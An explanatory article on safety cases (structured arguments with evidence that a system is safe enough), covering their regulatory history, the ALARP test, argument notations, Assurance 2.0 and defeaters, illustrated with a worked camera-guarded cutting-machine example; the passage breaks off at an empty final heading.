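# Safety cases for AI systems: their structure, their reusable patterns, and how these differ from conformity assessment

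## What a safety case is and where it comes from

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies and public bodies write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore platforms, aircraft, military equipment and self-driving cars, usually before a decision to build, buy, license or start using the system. The practice took shape in Britain, where a series of industrial accidents led regulators to ask operators for a reasoned account of why their plants were safe. Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, has grown since 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

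### The definition, part by part

Writers on both AI and older technologies take their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), better known as Defence Standard 00-56. The standard defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is "safe for a given application ...".

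When a factory installs a system to stop a cutting machine whenever a person enters the danger zone around it, the supplier might hand over a folder of test reports. To be a safety case, the folder also needs an argument for why those tests are enough to conclude that the machine is safe. The argument uses claims, which are statements about the system or its setting that are either true or false. It might start from the claim that the blade will not injure someone who walks into the zone, and support that claim with three others: the sensor detects the person at the edge of the zone, the stop signal reaches the brake, and the blade stops before the person can touch it. If one of the three turns out to be false, a reader can see exactly where the reasoning fails.

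Under the standard, the depth of the argument depends on the potential risk, the system's complexity and how unfamiliar the circumstances are. According to ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's guidance for its own equipment projects, the length can range from a few pages for fairly low-risk equipment to very much more for a nuclear licence.

Evidence for the stopping system would include measured stopping times, sensor trials, calculations of how fast people walk or run, and maintenance records. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to supply diverse evidence, so that an error in one item does not undermine the whole argument. If every stopping time came from one test rig with a faulty clock, taking more measurements would not correct the error. ASEMS also treats arguments based on evidence about the product itself as more credible than arguments based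 on how the developers built it.

The "given application" and "given environment" limit what a case covers. The standard counts people and procedures as parts of a system, along with hardware and software, so the case must include the worker who restarts the cutting machine. A case for trained adults in a well-lit hall does not carry over to a dusty sawmill, where the sensor detects less, or to an open day with children, who are smaller and may run. The use, users, environment and system version make up the operating context, and a safety case holds only within it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to AI models, where the context includes who can access the model and how. Its sketch of a safety case leaves a margin for capabilities a model may gain from a year of better prompting and supporting software, and from limited further training.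 Once progress has used up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

Buhl and colleagues also point out that the conclusion of a safety case, that the system is safe enough, is about an outcome. A system can still injure people even if its design follows the relevant standard and its developers test it with the best available methods. Evidence of compliance and testing can support the conclusion but cannot replace it.

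### How safe is safe enough

"Safe" in the definition does not mean free of danger. The standard explains it using a few terms, which a wet staircase can illustrate.

A hazard is something that can cause harm. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for staff of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the example of water on a staircase. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how serious it would be, so a puddle at the top of a long flight poses a greater risk than the same puddle on the lowest step. Residual risk is what remains after precautions, since a visitor may still slip after someone has mopped the stairs and fitted a handrail. A risk is tolerable if people will live with it for some benefit, as they do when they take the stairs to reach the next floor.

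According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, people tolerate such risks in the expectation that somebody will assess them properly, keep the residual risk as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically. The Ministry of Defence accepts risks above the tolerable band only in exceptional circumstances. Risks below the band are "broadly acceptable", which means they are so low that nobody has to prove that they could not be lower.

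"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, means that whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the next step would require a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to the gain. The owner of the staircase should fit the handrail, but need not replace a sound staircase to make each step a centimetre deeper. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, in which the court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. HSE gives the extreme examples of spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees, which is grossly disproportionate, and spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, which is not.

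ALARP requires more of a firm than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which the firm adopts a measure if the benefit exceeds the cost. Under ALARP, the firm must adopt the measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose that a second sensor on the cutting machine would cost £10,000 over the machine's life and prevent injuries valued at £8,000. The factory would not fit the sensor under the ordinary test, but under ALARP it would probably have to, because the cost is not grossly disproportionate. HSE gives no simple formula for gross disproportion, but it expects firms to accept a greater disproportion when the risk is larger. In most cases, its inspectors compare a firm's precautions with recognised good practice instead of calculating costs and benefits. They return to first principles where a situation is complex or a technology is too new for good practice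 to exist.

A risk can meet this test and still lead to an accident, which HSE admits is an uncomfortable thought for many people. A sound safety case therefore does not guarantee that there will be no accident.

### From prescribed rules to an argued case

The British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, a 1957 fire in a plutonium production pile at Windscale led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate. The UK Parliament's *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the early legislation and barred everyone except the state's Atomic Energy Authority from running a reactor without a site licence. Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of the safety case to that year. The duty to write one is in the licence rather than the Act, and *Safety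 Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a review by an Australian offshore safety official, describes it as a standard licence condition. The conditions applied by ONR, the present nuclear regulator, still require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, as well as periodic review.

The chemical industry followed after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 workers in 1974 and a plant at Seveso, in Italy, released dioxin in 1976. A European directive and then British regulations in 1984 required manufacturers to write safety reports on their most hazardous sites. The British regulations did not cover offshore installations (Barrell, 1992, *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*).

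On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and his report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations. The first was that regulations should require the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The government accepted every recommendation, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992. Hudson wrote in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* that after November 1995 it would be an offence to operate an installation without a safety case approved by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

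Two older rules about factory machinery, both quoted by Wilkinson, illustrate the change. Under prescriptive regulation, the law specifies the precaution. For example, the Power Press Regulations of 1965 said that nobody could use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. Under goal-setting regulation, the law states the result and the company chooses the means. The Factories Act of 1961 required employers to fence every dangerous part of a machine securely, but left them to work out which parts were dangerous and what sort of fence would do.

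Wilkinson reports that many people credited the prescriptive rules for power presses, together with the inspectors who enforced them, with a dramatic fall in accidents. But a company can obey every such rule without ever examining its system as a whole, and Buhl and colleagues trace the rise of safety cases to that complaint. For example, a factory could keep exactly the required distance between the cutting machine's sensor and its blade, even though a worn brake meant the blade no longer stopped in time.

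Under the new offshore regulations, the operator had to do the examining and demonstrate in a safety case that its arrangements for safe operation were adequate. HSE then had to accept or reject the case. Barrell, who ran HSE's offshore division while the regulations were being prepared, contrasted this with the onshore rules of 1984, under which a report only had to give certain information. The new regime also allowed for different designs. When companies objected that the draft guidance on temporary refuges, where a crew shelters during an emergency, suited only large platforms, Barrell replied that each operator should decide what refuge its installation needed and then show in its safety case that the refuge was adequate. He did not accept that everything was negotiable, and some minimum standards stayed.

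Operators were still bound by rules. Once the regulator accepts a case, Wilkinson explains, running the installation in any other way is an offence, so the operator has in effect written its own prescriptions. He argues that the main benefit comes from the work of preparing the case. One operator, while preparing its case, found long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on modifications. As the regulations approached, another moved its living quarters to a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge. These are an official's anecdotes, and Buhl and colleagues concede there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

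### Who writes the case, who reads it and who accepts the risk

The organisation that creates the risk normally writes the case because, according to Wilkinson, a regulator cannot be on site all the time and only the operator knows the installation in enough depth. In British defence projects, a contractor does much of the writing on behalf of a Duty Holder, the ministry official specifically responsible for the system's safety. ASEMS advises against leaving the contractor to write the case alone, since the people who will use the equipment know more about how it operates in practice. For frontier AI, Buhl and colleagues have the developer write the case, an internal or external reviewer check it, and a board of directors or a regulator make the decision.

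Few readers need the whole safety case, which includes all of a project's analyses, test records and safety decisions. Most use a safety case report, which summarises the argument and evidence at one point in time. An approving manager wants a short account of why the system is safe, while a regulator wants the technical detail. Within the ministry, the project's safety committee and its independent safety auditor, if it has one, review the report before anyone authorises it.

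The project member with formally delegated responsibility for safety signs the report and, by authorising it, accepts the project's safety risks. For land systems, the Duty Holder signs as well. ASEMS states explicitly that a regulator's approval does not remove this responsibility. Barrell made the same point about oil companies, which remained responsible for safety on their platforms even after HSE had accepted their safety cases. If the evidence is insufficient, the report should record that the system is not safe enough, and the Duty Holder then decides whether anyone may use it.

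A safety case needs revising after it is accepted, because the facts on which its argument rests can change. The brake on the cutting machine may wear, a manager may raise the blade speed, or an update may alter how the sensor's software recognises a person. Any of these can make a claim false that was true when the case was accepted. ASEMS lists reasons to revise a case, including new activities, changes of role or environment, accidents, inspection findings and use beyond the original design life. It also tells staff to keep trying to refute the argument while the system is in service, and to withdraw the system if the counter-evidence is serious enough. The case must be kept up to date until disposal, since taking a system apart can bring safety requirements that did not apply while it was running. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on frontier AI for concentrating on the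 moment of deployment, whereas engineers in older industries build the case from the first design decisions through to decommissioning.

Barrell acknowledged that preparing a safety case is complex and takes a great deal of management time, so developers have good reason not to start from scratch with each new system. They can use a safety-case pattern, which is a reusable argument with blanks to fill in for each system. They can also seek a certificate, in which an independent body formally states that a product meets specified requirements. A developer might present either to a regulator or a customer as grounds for trusting an AI system. What does each show about that system?

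## How claims, arguments and evidence fit together

Readers need to know the parts of an argument and how they connect to judge a safety-case pattern or a finished case. Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the claim that the system is safe at the top, more specific claims below it, and test results and other evidence at the bottom. The two popular notations for these trees both resemble a scheme that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin devised for arguments of every kind.

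### Toulmin's scheme and the two notations

Suppose a foreman says that a cutting machine is safe because its blade stopped in time in all of yesterday's tests. In Toulmin's terms, the claim is that the machine is safe, and the data are the test results. The argument also needs a warrant, a rule that leads from the data to the claim, which here is that a blade that stopped in time yesterday will also stop in time today. Macmillan's student guide *Identifying elements of an argument* notes that warrants may be stated or unstated, and the foreman left his unstated. Once he states it, somebody will ask how fast the brake wears, and his answer would be backing for the warrant. If he added "probably" to his claim, that would be a qualifier, which limits the claim.

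Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE, comes from Adelard, a British safety consultancy. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example of a claim. An argument describes how a claim is supported, for example by considering the safety of each subsystem. Evidence is a reference to a source such as a hardware reliability report. "Argument" has a narrower meaning in CAE than in ordinary speech, where it covers the whole chain of reasoning. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument as a rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim they are investigating, which is close to Toulmin's warrant.

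Researchers at the University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s because they saw problems in expressing safety arguments with Toulmin's method. A group of users published it as a standard in 2011. In GSN, a claim is called a goal, the approach to supporting it is a strategy, and the evidence, typically a test report, is a solution. Three more elements sit beside the tree. Context gives definitions, scope or a reference to a document, such as the floor plan that marks the danger zone. An assumption is a statement taken as true without support, for example that only adults work in the hall. A justification explains why a goal or strategy is appropriate. Assurance Platform's *Element Types Guide* gives the example of a team that includes a claim about accuracy because its contract and regulatory guidance require accuracy.

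The terms correspond roughly as follows.

| Part of the argument | Toulmin | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement to be shown | Claim | Claim | Goal |
| The facts at the bottom | Data | Evidence | Solution |
| The rule that leads to the statement | Warrant | Argument | Strategy |
| The reason to trust the rule | Backing | Side-claim or written justification | Justification |
| A statement taken as true | No separate part | Claim marked as an assumption | Assumption |
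| Definitions and scope | No separate part | Notes attached to the claim | Context |

Toulmin's scheme matches a safety case only loosely because it describes a single step, whereas a safety case chains many steps together. A claim in the middle of the tree serves as data for the claim above it and needs data from below. A GSN strategy also tends to describe how a goal was divided ("argue over each hazard") without explaining why the division is good enough, so a complete warrant often needs both a strategy and a justification.

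Both notations let authors leave steps out. Adelard permits a direct link between claims if the intended audience understands the approach, and many GSN diagrams connect a goal to its subgoals with no strategy in between. Two readers can then fill the gap with different reasons. GSN contexts cause a similar problem. If the context beside the top goal is "camera system, version 3.2", one reader may take it as a definition of the system, while another takes it as an assertion that the factory has installed version 3.2. That assertion could be false, so the authors should write it as a claim and support it.

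The *SACM Argumentation Metamodel*, from the software standards consortium OMG, gives software that has to handle either notation a common model of claims, references to evidence and the links between them.

### What the international standard requires

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 is the international standard for the structure of these arguments. It uses the broader term "assurance case" because such cases also cover security, reliability and other properties. Its current edition, *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines an assurance case as an "auditable artefact that provides a convincing and sound argument for a claim", based on tangible evidence and in a given context. An argument is sound if its premises are all true and its conclusion follows from them.

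Under the standard, an assurance case has a main part, a set of evidence items and a report that introduces the case. The main part is a "supported claim", which is a claim with an argument for it and any context it needs. The argument must either derive the claim from other supported claims or point to an item of evidence. Authors may leave a placeholder for an argument they haven't written yet, but the case is incomplete until they replace it and every branch ends in evidence.

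Each item of evidence must include the artefact itself, the scope where it applies, its uncertainty and its assumptions. For a report on the cutting machine's stopping times, the scope might be one model of brake at temperatures between 5 and 35 degrees. The uncertainty would cover the accuracy of the clock and the trustworthiness of the laboratory. One assumption might be that the technicians fitted the heaviest blade the machine can take. The standard also requires every identifier in the case to be unambiguous, and the authors must show how their own layout maps to the standard's structure.

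ISO/IEC/IEEE let authors choose a notation and set no requirements for the quality of the contents. A reviewer can confirm that a case has all the required parts and still find it unpersuasive. The definition requires a sound argument, but nobody can tell from the structure alone whether the premises are true.

The 2011 edition, now withdrawn, specified the content of claims in more detail. As adopted by IEEE (2011), it required a claim to state a property, the limits on its value, the permitted uncertainty and the conditions under which the claim applies. "The system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 adults who walk into the zone under the hall's normal lighting, at 95% confidence" would meet these requirements, while "The camera works" meets none of them. Authors also had to justify their choice of top claim and their method of reasoning. In the 2022 edition, they "may" record a justification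 for a step of reasoning in its context.

### Choosing the top claim and the acceptance criterion

The standard does not restrict the choice of top claim. The claim may come from the requirements of customers and other stakeholders, from an authority that has to approve the system, or from the developer's own needs. According to the 2011 text, the choice needs a justification because everything else in the case follows from it.

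A good top claim names the harm, the people and the place. For example, a camera supplier could claim that in this hall, with trained adults and version 3.2 of the system, the blade is acceptably unlikely to injure anyone who enters the danger zone. Claiming only that the camera detects people reliably would be too narrow, because the blade could still injure someone if the brake were worn. If the supplier claimed instead that the factory is safe, it would also have to cover forklifts and fire exits.

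A claim that a system is "acceptably safe" requires an acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk is too much. One option is an absolute limit, such as a chance of injury below 1 in 1,000 per machine per year. Engineers have derived such limits from the principle of minimum endogenous mortality, under which a technical system must not add significantly to the risk of death that people already face. With a fixed limit, testers know what they have to demonstrate, but the limit can be too low for any practical amount of testing to show that the system meets it.

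Another option is to compare the system with a baseline. The French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good", requires a new technical system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. If the camera replaces a light curtain (a row of beams that stops the machine when a person breaks one), the light curtain's accident record provides the baseline. Where no comparable technology exists, human performance can be the baseline. For example, developers of self-driving cars compare their cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. Lee and colleagues note that many AI systems are compared with human or automated systems that nobody has formally certified. How much assurance such a comparison gives depends on how safe the baseline is.

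The remaining option is to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, the ALARP test that HSE applies. Passing this test shows that a firm made a proper effort, but the remaining risk may still be too high. Software that misreads 1 stop sign in 200 might be as good as current technology allows and still be unfit to drive a car. With only an absolute limit, a firm could meet it and leave a cheap improvement undone. Combining the two gives the top claim two branches, each with its own evidence. Trials can show that the risk is below the limit, and a record of the precautions the firm considered and their costs can show that no reasonable one is missing.

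### Five steps for building an argument

In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) analysed real cases and derived a small set of standard argument steps, known as CAE blocks. Bloomfield and John Rushby later made these blocks the core of a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. Their *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) allows only five steps: decomposition, substitution, concretion, calculation and evidence incorporation. They argue that this restriction makes a case easier to build, because its writers have fewer choices and know what each step has to achieve.

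A step in the argument leads from one or more subclaims to a parent claim. It usually has a side-claim too, which states the condition under which the subclaims are enough. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says the subclaims and side-claim together should make the parent claim logically inescapable. If they only make it likely, whoever writes the safety case should flag the step and examine it with special care. Like any other claim, a side-claim needs its own argument and evidence.

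Decomposition divides a claim into parts by component, hazard, operating mode, environment or phase of the system's life. The side-condition is that the parts cover the whole and that the parent claim follows if every part holds. Either condition can fail. An aeroplane with safe wheels, a safe rudder and safe wings may still be unsafe, because safety also depends on how the parts work together. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from Holloway in which a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The argument is that Tim has met all the legal requirements, had no accidents, earned a reputation for driving safely and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. These points seem reasonable, but Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether they are the most important ones and whether they are sufficient. A father would also want to know about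 the accident rates of young men. The Alan Turing Institute warns that it can be hard to identify a set of lower claims that is both necessary and sufficient.

Substitution transfers a claim from one object to another, or replaces one property with another that guarantees it. American medical device makers use it when they argue that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The side-condition is that the two are equivalent in every respect that matters to the claim. If a supplier measures stopping times on a copy of the cutting machine, the results apply to the factory's machine only if both have the same brake, blade and controller.

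Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one. For example, the claim that a factory machine is "acceptably safe" might become a claim that the chance of injury per year is below a set maximum. The step is valid only if the precise claim covers everything the vague one was meant to cover. If only amputations counted as injuries, the machine could meet the limit while giving workers deep cuts every month.

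A calculation step computes the value in the parent claim from values in the subclaims. The formula has to be right for the system, and its premises have to hold. For example, if two cameras each miss 1 person in 100, multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000, which is correct only if the cameras fail independently. If both run the same software and struggle to detect people in dark overalls, the second camera might miss half of the people the first one misses, which would make the joint rate 1 in 200.

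Evidence incorporation connects the lowest claim to a document, record or measurement. Its side-condition is that the evidence is genuine, applies to this system and establishes the claim directly above it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this lowest claim the measured claim. It states only what the evidence is, for instance that a set of software tests reached a certain coverage and found no faults. A substitution step then leads to the useful claim, which states what the evidence means, such as that the program contains no unreachable code. Separating the two claims makes it harder to move from "we found no problem" to "there is no problem" without giving a reason.

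### The camera system, claim by claim

Suppose a camera hangs above the cutting machine and sends its images to a neural network, a program trained on example pictures to recognise people. When the network recognises someone inside the danger zone, a controller cuts the power and applies the brake. The figures below are invented for illustration.

The top claim is that the blade is acceptably unlikely to injure anyone who enters the zone. The first step divides "acceptably" into a limit on the risk and the ALARP test. For the limit, a concretion step replaces the vague claim with the precise claim that the chance of the blade injuring someone is below 1 in 1,000 per year. The side-claim is that "injures" includes every wound the blade can cause, and that the factory has a good reason for choosing that number.

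The authors then decompose the precise claim by hazard and give each hazard a share of the limit.

| Hazard | Yearly limit | Main claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network does not recognise the person | 5 in 10,000 | The chance of missing a person is below 1 in 1,000 entries | Staged entries |
| The blade stops too late | 2 in 10,000 | The blade stops before a person can reach it | Stopping times, walking speeds |
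| The machine restarts with someone inside | 2 in 10,000 | The blade stays locked until a worker has checked the zone and pressed a button outside it | Design documents, restart tests |
| The camera or its cable fails | 1 in 10,000 | The brake comes on if no new image arrives for a tenth of a second | Tests with the cable pulled out |

The four shares add up to 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000. This sum cannot understate the combined risk from the listed hazards, even if two sometimes occur together. It could be too low if a hazard is missing from the list, so the decomposition needs the side-claim that the blade has no other way of injuring a person who enters. Evidence for this would be a hazard analysis by a competent team using an accepted method. Bloomfield and Rushby advise citing such an analysis in the argument and leaving its details in a separate document, because otherwise the argument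 becomes too large to follow.

The claim about late stopping rests on a calculation. The camera and network take 0.15 seconds to recognise a person, the signal takes 0.05 seconds to reach the brake, and the blade takes 0.3 seconds to stop, for a total of 0.5 seconds. If the edge of the zone is 1 metre beyond arm's reach of the blade, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second gets 0.8 metres into the zone before the blade stops. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres and could touch the blade while it is still turning. The case therefore needs a claim that nobody enters faster than 2 metres per second, perhaps because the only way in is through a narrow gate with a latch.

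The limit for unrecognised people comes from another calculation. Suppose people enter the zone at most five times a year while the blade is turning, and at most 1 in 10 of those the network misses would touch the blade, because a rail stands in front of it. If the network misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000, the chance of an injury is below 5 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, which is 5 in 10,000 per year. The gate's log can support the number of entries, and observations of people near the rail can support the 1 in 10. The miss rate is harder to support. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, systems that use machine learning may lack the structure and design that engineers would otherwise use to explain why a system has its claimed properties. Evidence for the miss rate therefore has to come mainly from trials.

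### How many trials the claim needs

In each trial, a person walks into the zone and the test team records whether the network recognises them. Suppose that the true chance of a miss is exactly 1 in 1,000, which is just too high to satisfy the claim. The network then recognises the person with a probability of 0.999 in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a miss is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.999ⁿ. The team wants this chance to be 5% or less, and the smallest number that achieves it is 2,995:

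0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.04996

A worse network would be even less likely to pass. So if the team accepts the claim only after 2,995 trials without a miss, an inadequate network has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, which is what 95% confidence means here. The probability that this particular network meets the limit also depends on how good the team had reason to think it was before the trials, so it may not be 95%. The required number of trials is about 3 divided by the limit, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials.

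If the team wants to allow for one miss, it has to add the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none:

0.999ⁿ + *n* × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that satisfies this is about 4,740. The team has to choose between the two plans before it starts. Suppose it plans 2,995 trials, sees one miss and only then decides to continue to 4,740. A network with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

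A network that satisfies the claim can also fail the trials. One that misses 1 person in 2,000 satisfies the claim comfortably, but has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a miss. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A supplier that wants to pass reliably therefore needs a network much better than the limit. A supplier whose network fails has a reason to repeat the trials until it passes, so the safety case should report every series of trials, including the failed ones.

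### The claims behind the number

The team recorded 2,995 entries and no misses. Statistics can turn this measurement into the more useful claim that the chance of missing a person in the factory is below 1 in 1,000, but only under certain assumptions. If the safety case states those assumptions as claims, a reviewer can check each one for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case.

A safety case might claim that the team would have noticed every time the network failed to detect a person entering the zone. If the test equipment used the network's own output to decide when a person had entered, it would overlook the same people the network missed. The team could support the claim with a pressure mat at the edge of the zone and a test of the mat.

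The argument depends on the trials being independent, meaning that the result of one did not affect the chance of a miss in another. If 100 workers each walk in 30 times, the team records 3,000 trials. But if the network always recognises some people and never recognises others, each worker's 29 repeat entries add nothing. The team then has only 100 useful trials, which support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 3 in 100. Counting video frames as trials would be worse, because a camera that takes 30 images a second produces 2,995 in under 100 seconds. Testing many different people on different days, and checking whether misses in earlier tests came in clusters, could help show that the trials were independent.

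The argument also depends on the claim that "the trials were representative of real entries in this hall." With five entries a year, it would take about 600 years to collect 2,995 real ones, so the team has to stage them. Staged entries can easily omit conditions that occur in real ones. If 1 in 10 real entries involves a worker crouching to pick up a dropped tool, and the network misses 5% of crouching people, this group alone accounts for 5 missed people in every 1,000, five times the limit. Trials with only upright people would not reveal the problem. The team needs a record of how people actually enter, including their clothing, posture, lighting and dust, and a plan that reproduces the same mix. It also has to keep the network's training images out of the trials, since good results on familiar images are weak evidence of how the network will perform on new ones.

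One claim in the safety case is that the factory runs the same version that the team tested, including the network, the camera's position and settings, and the controller's software. Evidence could include an automatic check of the software each time the machine starts and a procedure that blocks unapproved updates. After the network is updated, the old trials are evidence about the previous network. The supplier can repeat them, or use a substitution step to argue that the new network is at least as good at recognising people. That step needs evidence too, because retraining on pictures of crouching workers might make the network worse at recognising people who carry boxes.

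Some owners of AI systems cannot support this last claim, however careful they are. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on another company's language model, which that company may update without notice. Evaluators of such applications may also lack a clear record of right and wrong answers. In the factory, the team can count misses because a person either entered the zone or did not. Without such facts to check against, evaluators have to infer safety from a comparison with an existing system or from indirect measures such as agreement among experts.

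## How to judge whether a safety case is convincing

A reviewer of the cutting machine's safety case needs to check whether the top claim follows from the claims below it, whether the evidence is good enough, and whether anything is missing. Even if the reasoning is sound and the test results are good, the supplier might have overlooked that a power cut releases the lock on the blade.

Assurance 2.0, which limits authors to five kinds of argument step, also sets a standard for each of these checks. In their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby require every step of reasoning to be deductive, every item of evidence to pass a credibility threshold, and the search for defeaters to be thorough enough to persuade the people with a stake in the decision.

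### Whether the reasoning holds

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "Every red machine is safe, this machine is red, so this machine is safe" is valid, but it isn't sound, because its first premise is false.

Under the restrictions in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), software can check an argument's validity from its diagram by confirming that every claim connects to a single top claim and that every branch ends in evidence or a declared assumption. People must still judge whether the premises are true, and they can at best find them reasonable or plausible.

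Checking the diagram does not reveal some faults in reasoning. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument about cyberattacks. They warn that words can change meaning between levels of an argument. For example, "uplift", the help an AI system gives an attacker, might have a stricter meaning at the top than at the bottom. They also warn about circular arguments. A developer might cite a test as evidence that a model lacks some ability when the test's designers had assumed the model lacked that ability.

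Bloomfield and Rushby insist on deductive steps because, if a step only makes its conclusion likely, the reasoning has a gap that may hide a danger. A side-claim closes the gap but does not remove the uncertainty, because the reviewer still has to decide whether to believe the side-claim.

### How much the evidence adds

A reviewer may feel confident in a claim after reading the evidence only because they were confident before. Assurance 2.0 therefore asks how much the evidence changes their view. One measure, named after the statistician I. J. Good, compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

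log [ P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false) ]

Evidence does not support a claim if it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. In the camera trials, a good network that misses 1 person in 10,000 passes 74% of the time, and a bad one that misses 1 in 1,000 passes 5% of the time. If those were the only two possibilities, a pass would be about 15 times as likely with the good network. But if 95% of suppliers with a good network have a certificate for their office procedures, and so do 90% of suppliers with a bad one, the ratio is only 1.06, and the certificate provides almost no evidence about the network.

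Even when the evidence is strong, a reviewer's conclusion depends partly on their earlier opinion. A reviewer who gave the network a 50% chance of being the good one should raise that to 94% after the trials, while one who started at 10% should raise it only to 62%. Further evidence adds most when it would be surprising if the claim were false, so repeating the stopping tests on the same rig adds little. Barrett and colleagues point out that Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold for how strong the evidence must be, because the required strength depends on the system and what could go wrong. Two careful reviewers could therefore reach different verdicts on the same test report.

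What engineers believe about a system before testing it matters most when failures have to be extremely rare. For airliners, the limit is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers know only that a system has run for a certain time without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Showing by testing alone that it meets the limit would take around 115,000 years. But if the engineers have good reason to be 95% confident that the software contains no critical faults, the same test can support a prediction covering about ten times as many hours. They also need assurance for only a few aircraft over the first few months, and can extend it as those aircraft fly. About 10,000 hours of testing might then be enough.

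Aircraft engineers get that initial confidence from understanding the design. Developers of large AI models mostly lack that understanding and rely on random tests and on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that these methods give very low confidence and recommends adding safeguards that engineers can verify thoroughly.

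### Looking for what is missing

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a maintenance log showing that the blade took 0.6 seconds to stop when the safety case claims 0.3. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, perhaps because nobody had calibrated the clock. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence, even if accurate, doesn't support the claim. For example, the technicians may have measured the stopping times accurately with a cold brake, but the brake gets hot in normal use.

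In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer records a defeater in the safety case itself, attached to whatever it attacks. It then needs an argument and evidence of its own, for or against. Until somebody settles it, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, all the way to the top. The record for the cutting machine might include these three:

| Doubt | What the team finds | Outcome |
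|---|---|---|
| The clock on the test rig was inaccurate | A laboratory calibrated it the week before | Refuted |
| A hot brake takes longer to stop the blade | After an hour's work it takes 0.4 seconds | Sustained: the factory fits a larger brake and repeats the tests |
| An earthquake could move the camera just before someone enters | The chance is far below the yearly limit | Accepted as a residual doubt |

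Refuted defeaters stay in the record, where later reviewers can see whether someone has already considered their objection. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should only restore people's earlier confidence or raise it above that level.

They suggest the team start with the defeaters that are most likely to be right, matter most to the top claim and take the least effort to investigate. If the system is already in use, finding a serious fault early also shortens the time people are exposed to it.

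The people who write a safety case are badly placed to find its weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues recommend several rounds of challenge, with the team revising the argument after each one. The team first imagines that the case has failed and asks what the most likely reason is. Then colleagues who did not work on the case attack it, followed by outsiders. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the biases of defence and prosecution pull in opposite directions. They also cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. The comparison with a trial works only if the challengers have enough time and access, and a reviewer given two days and a summary of a case that took a year to write has neither.

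Aviation accidents show why omissions deserve so much attention. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute accidents of modern aircraft to safety requirements that failed to deal with some hazard. They say none came from a failure to check that the software met its requirements. For example, the developers of the Boeing 737 MAX had not dealt properly with the danger from a single faulty sensor before the aircraft's two fatal crashes.

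### When to stop looking for doubts

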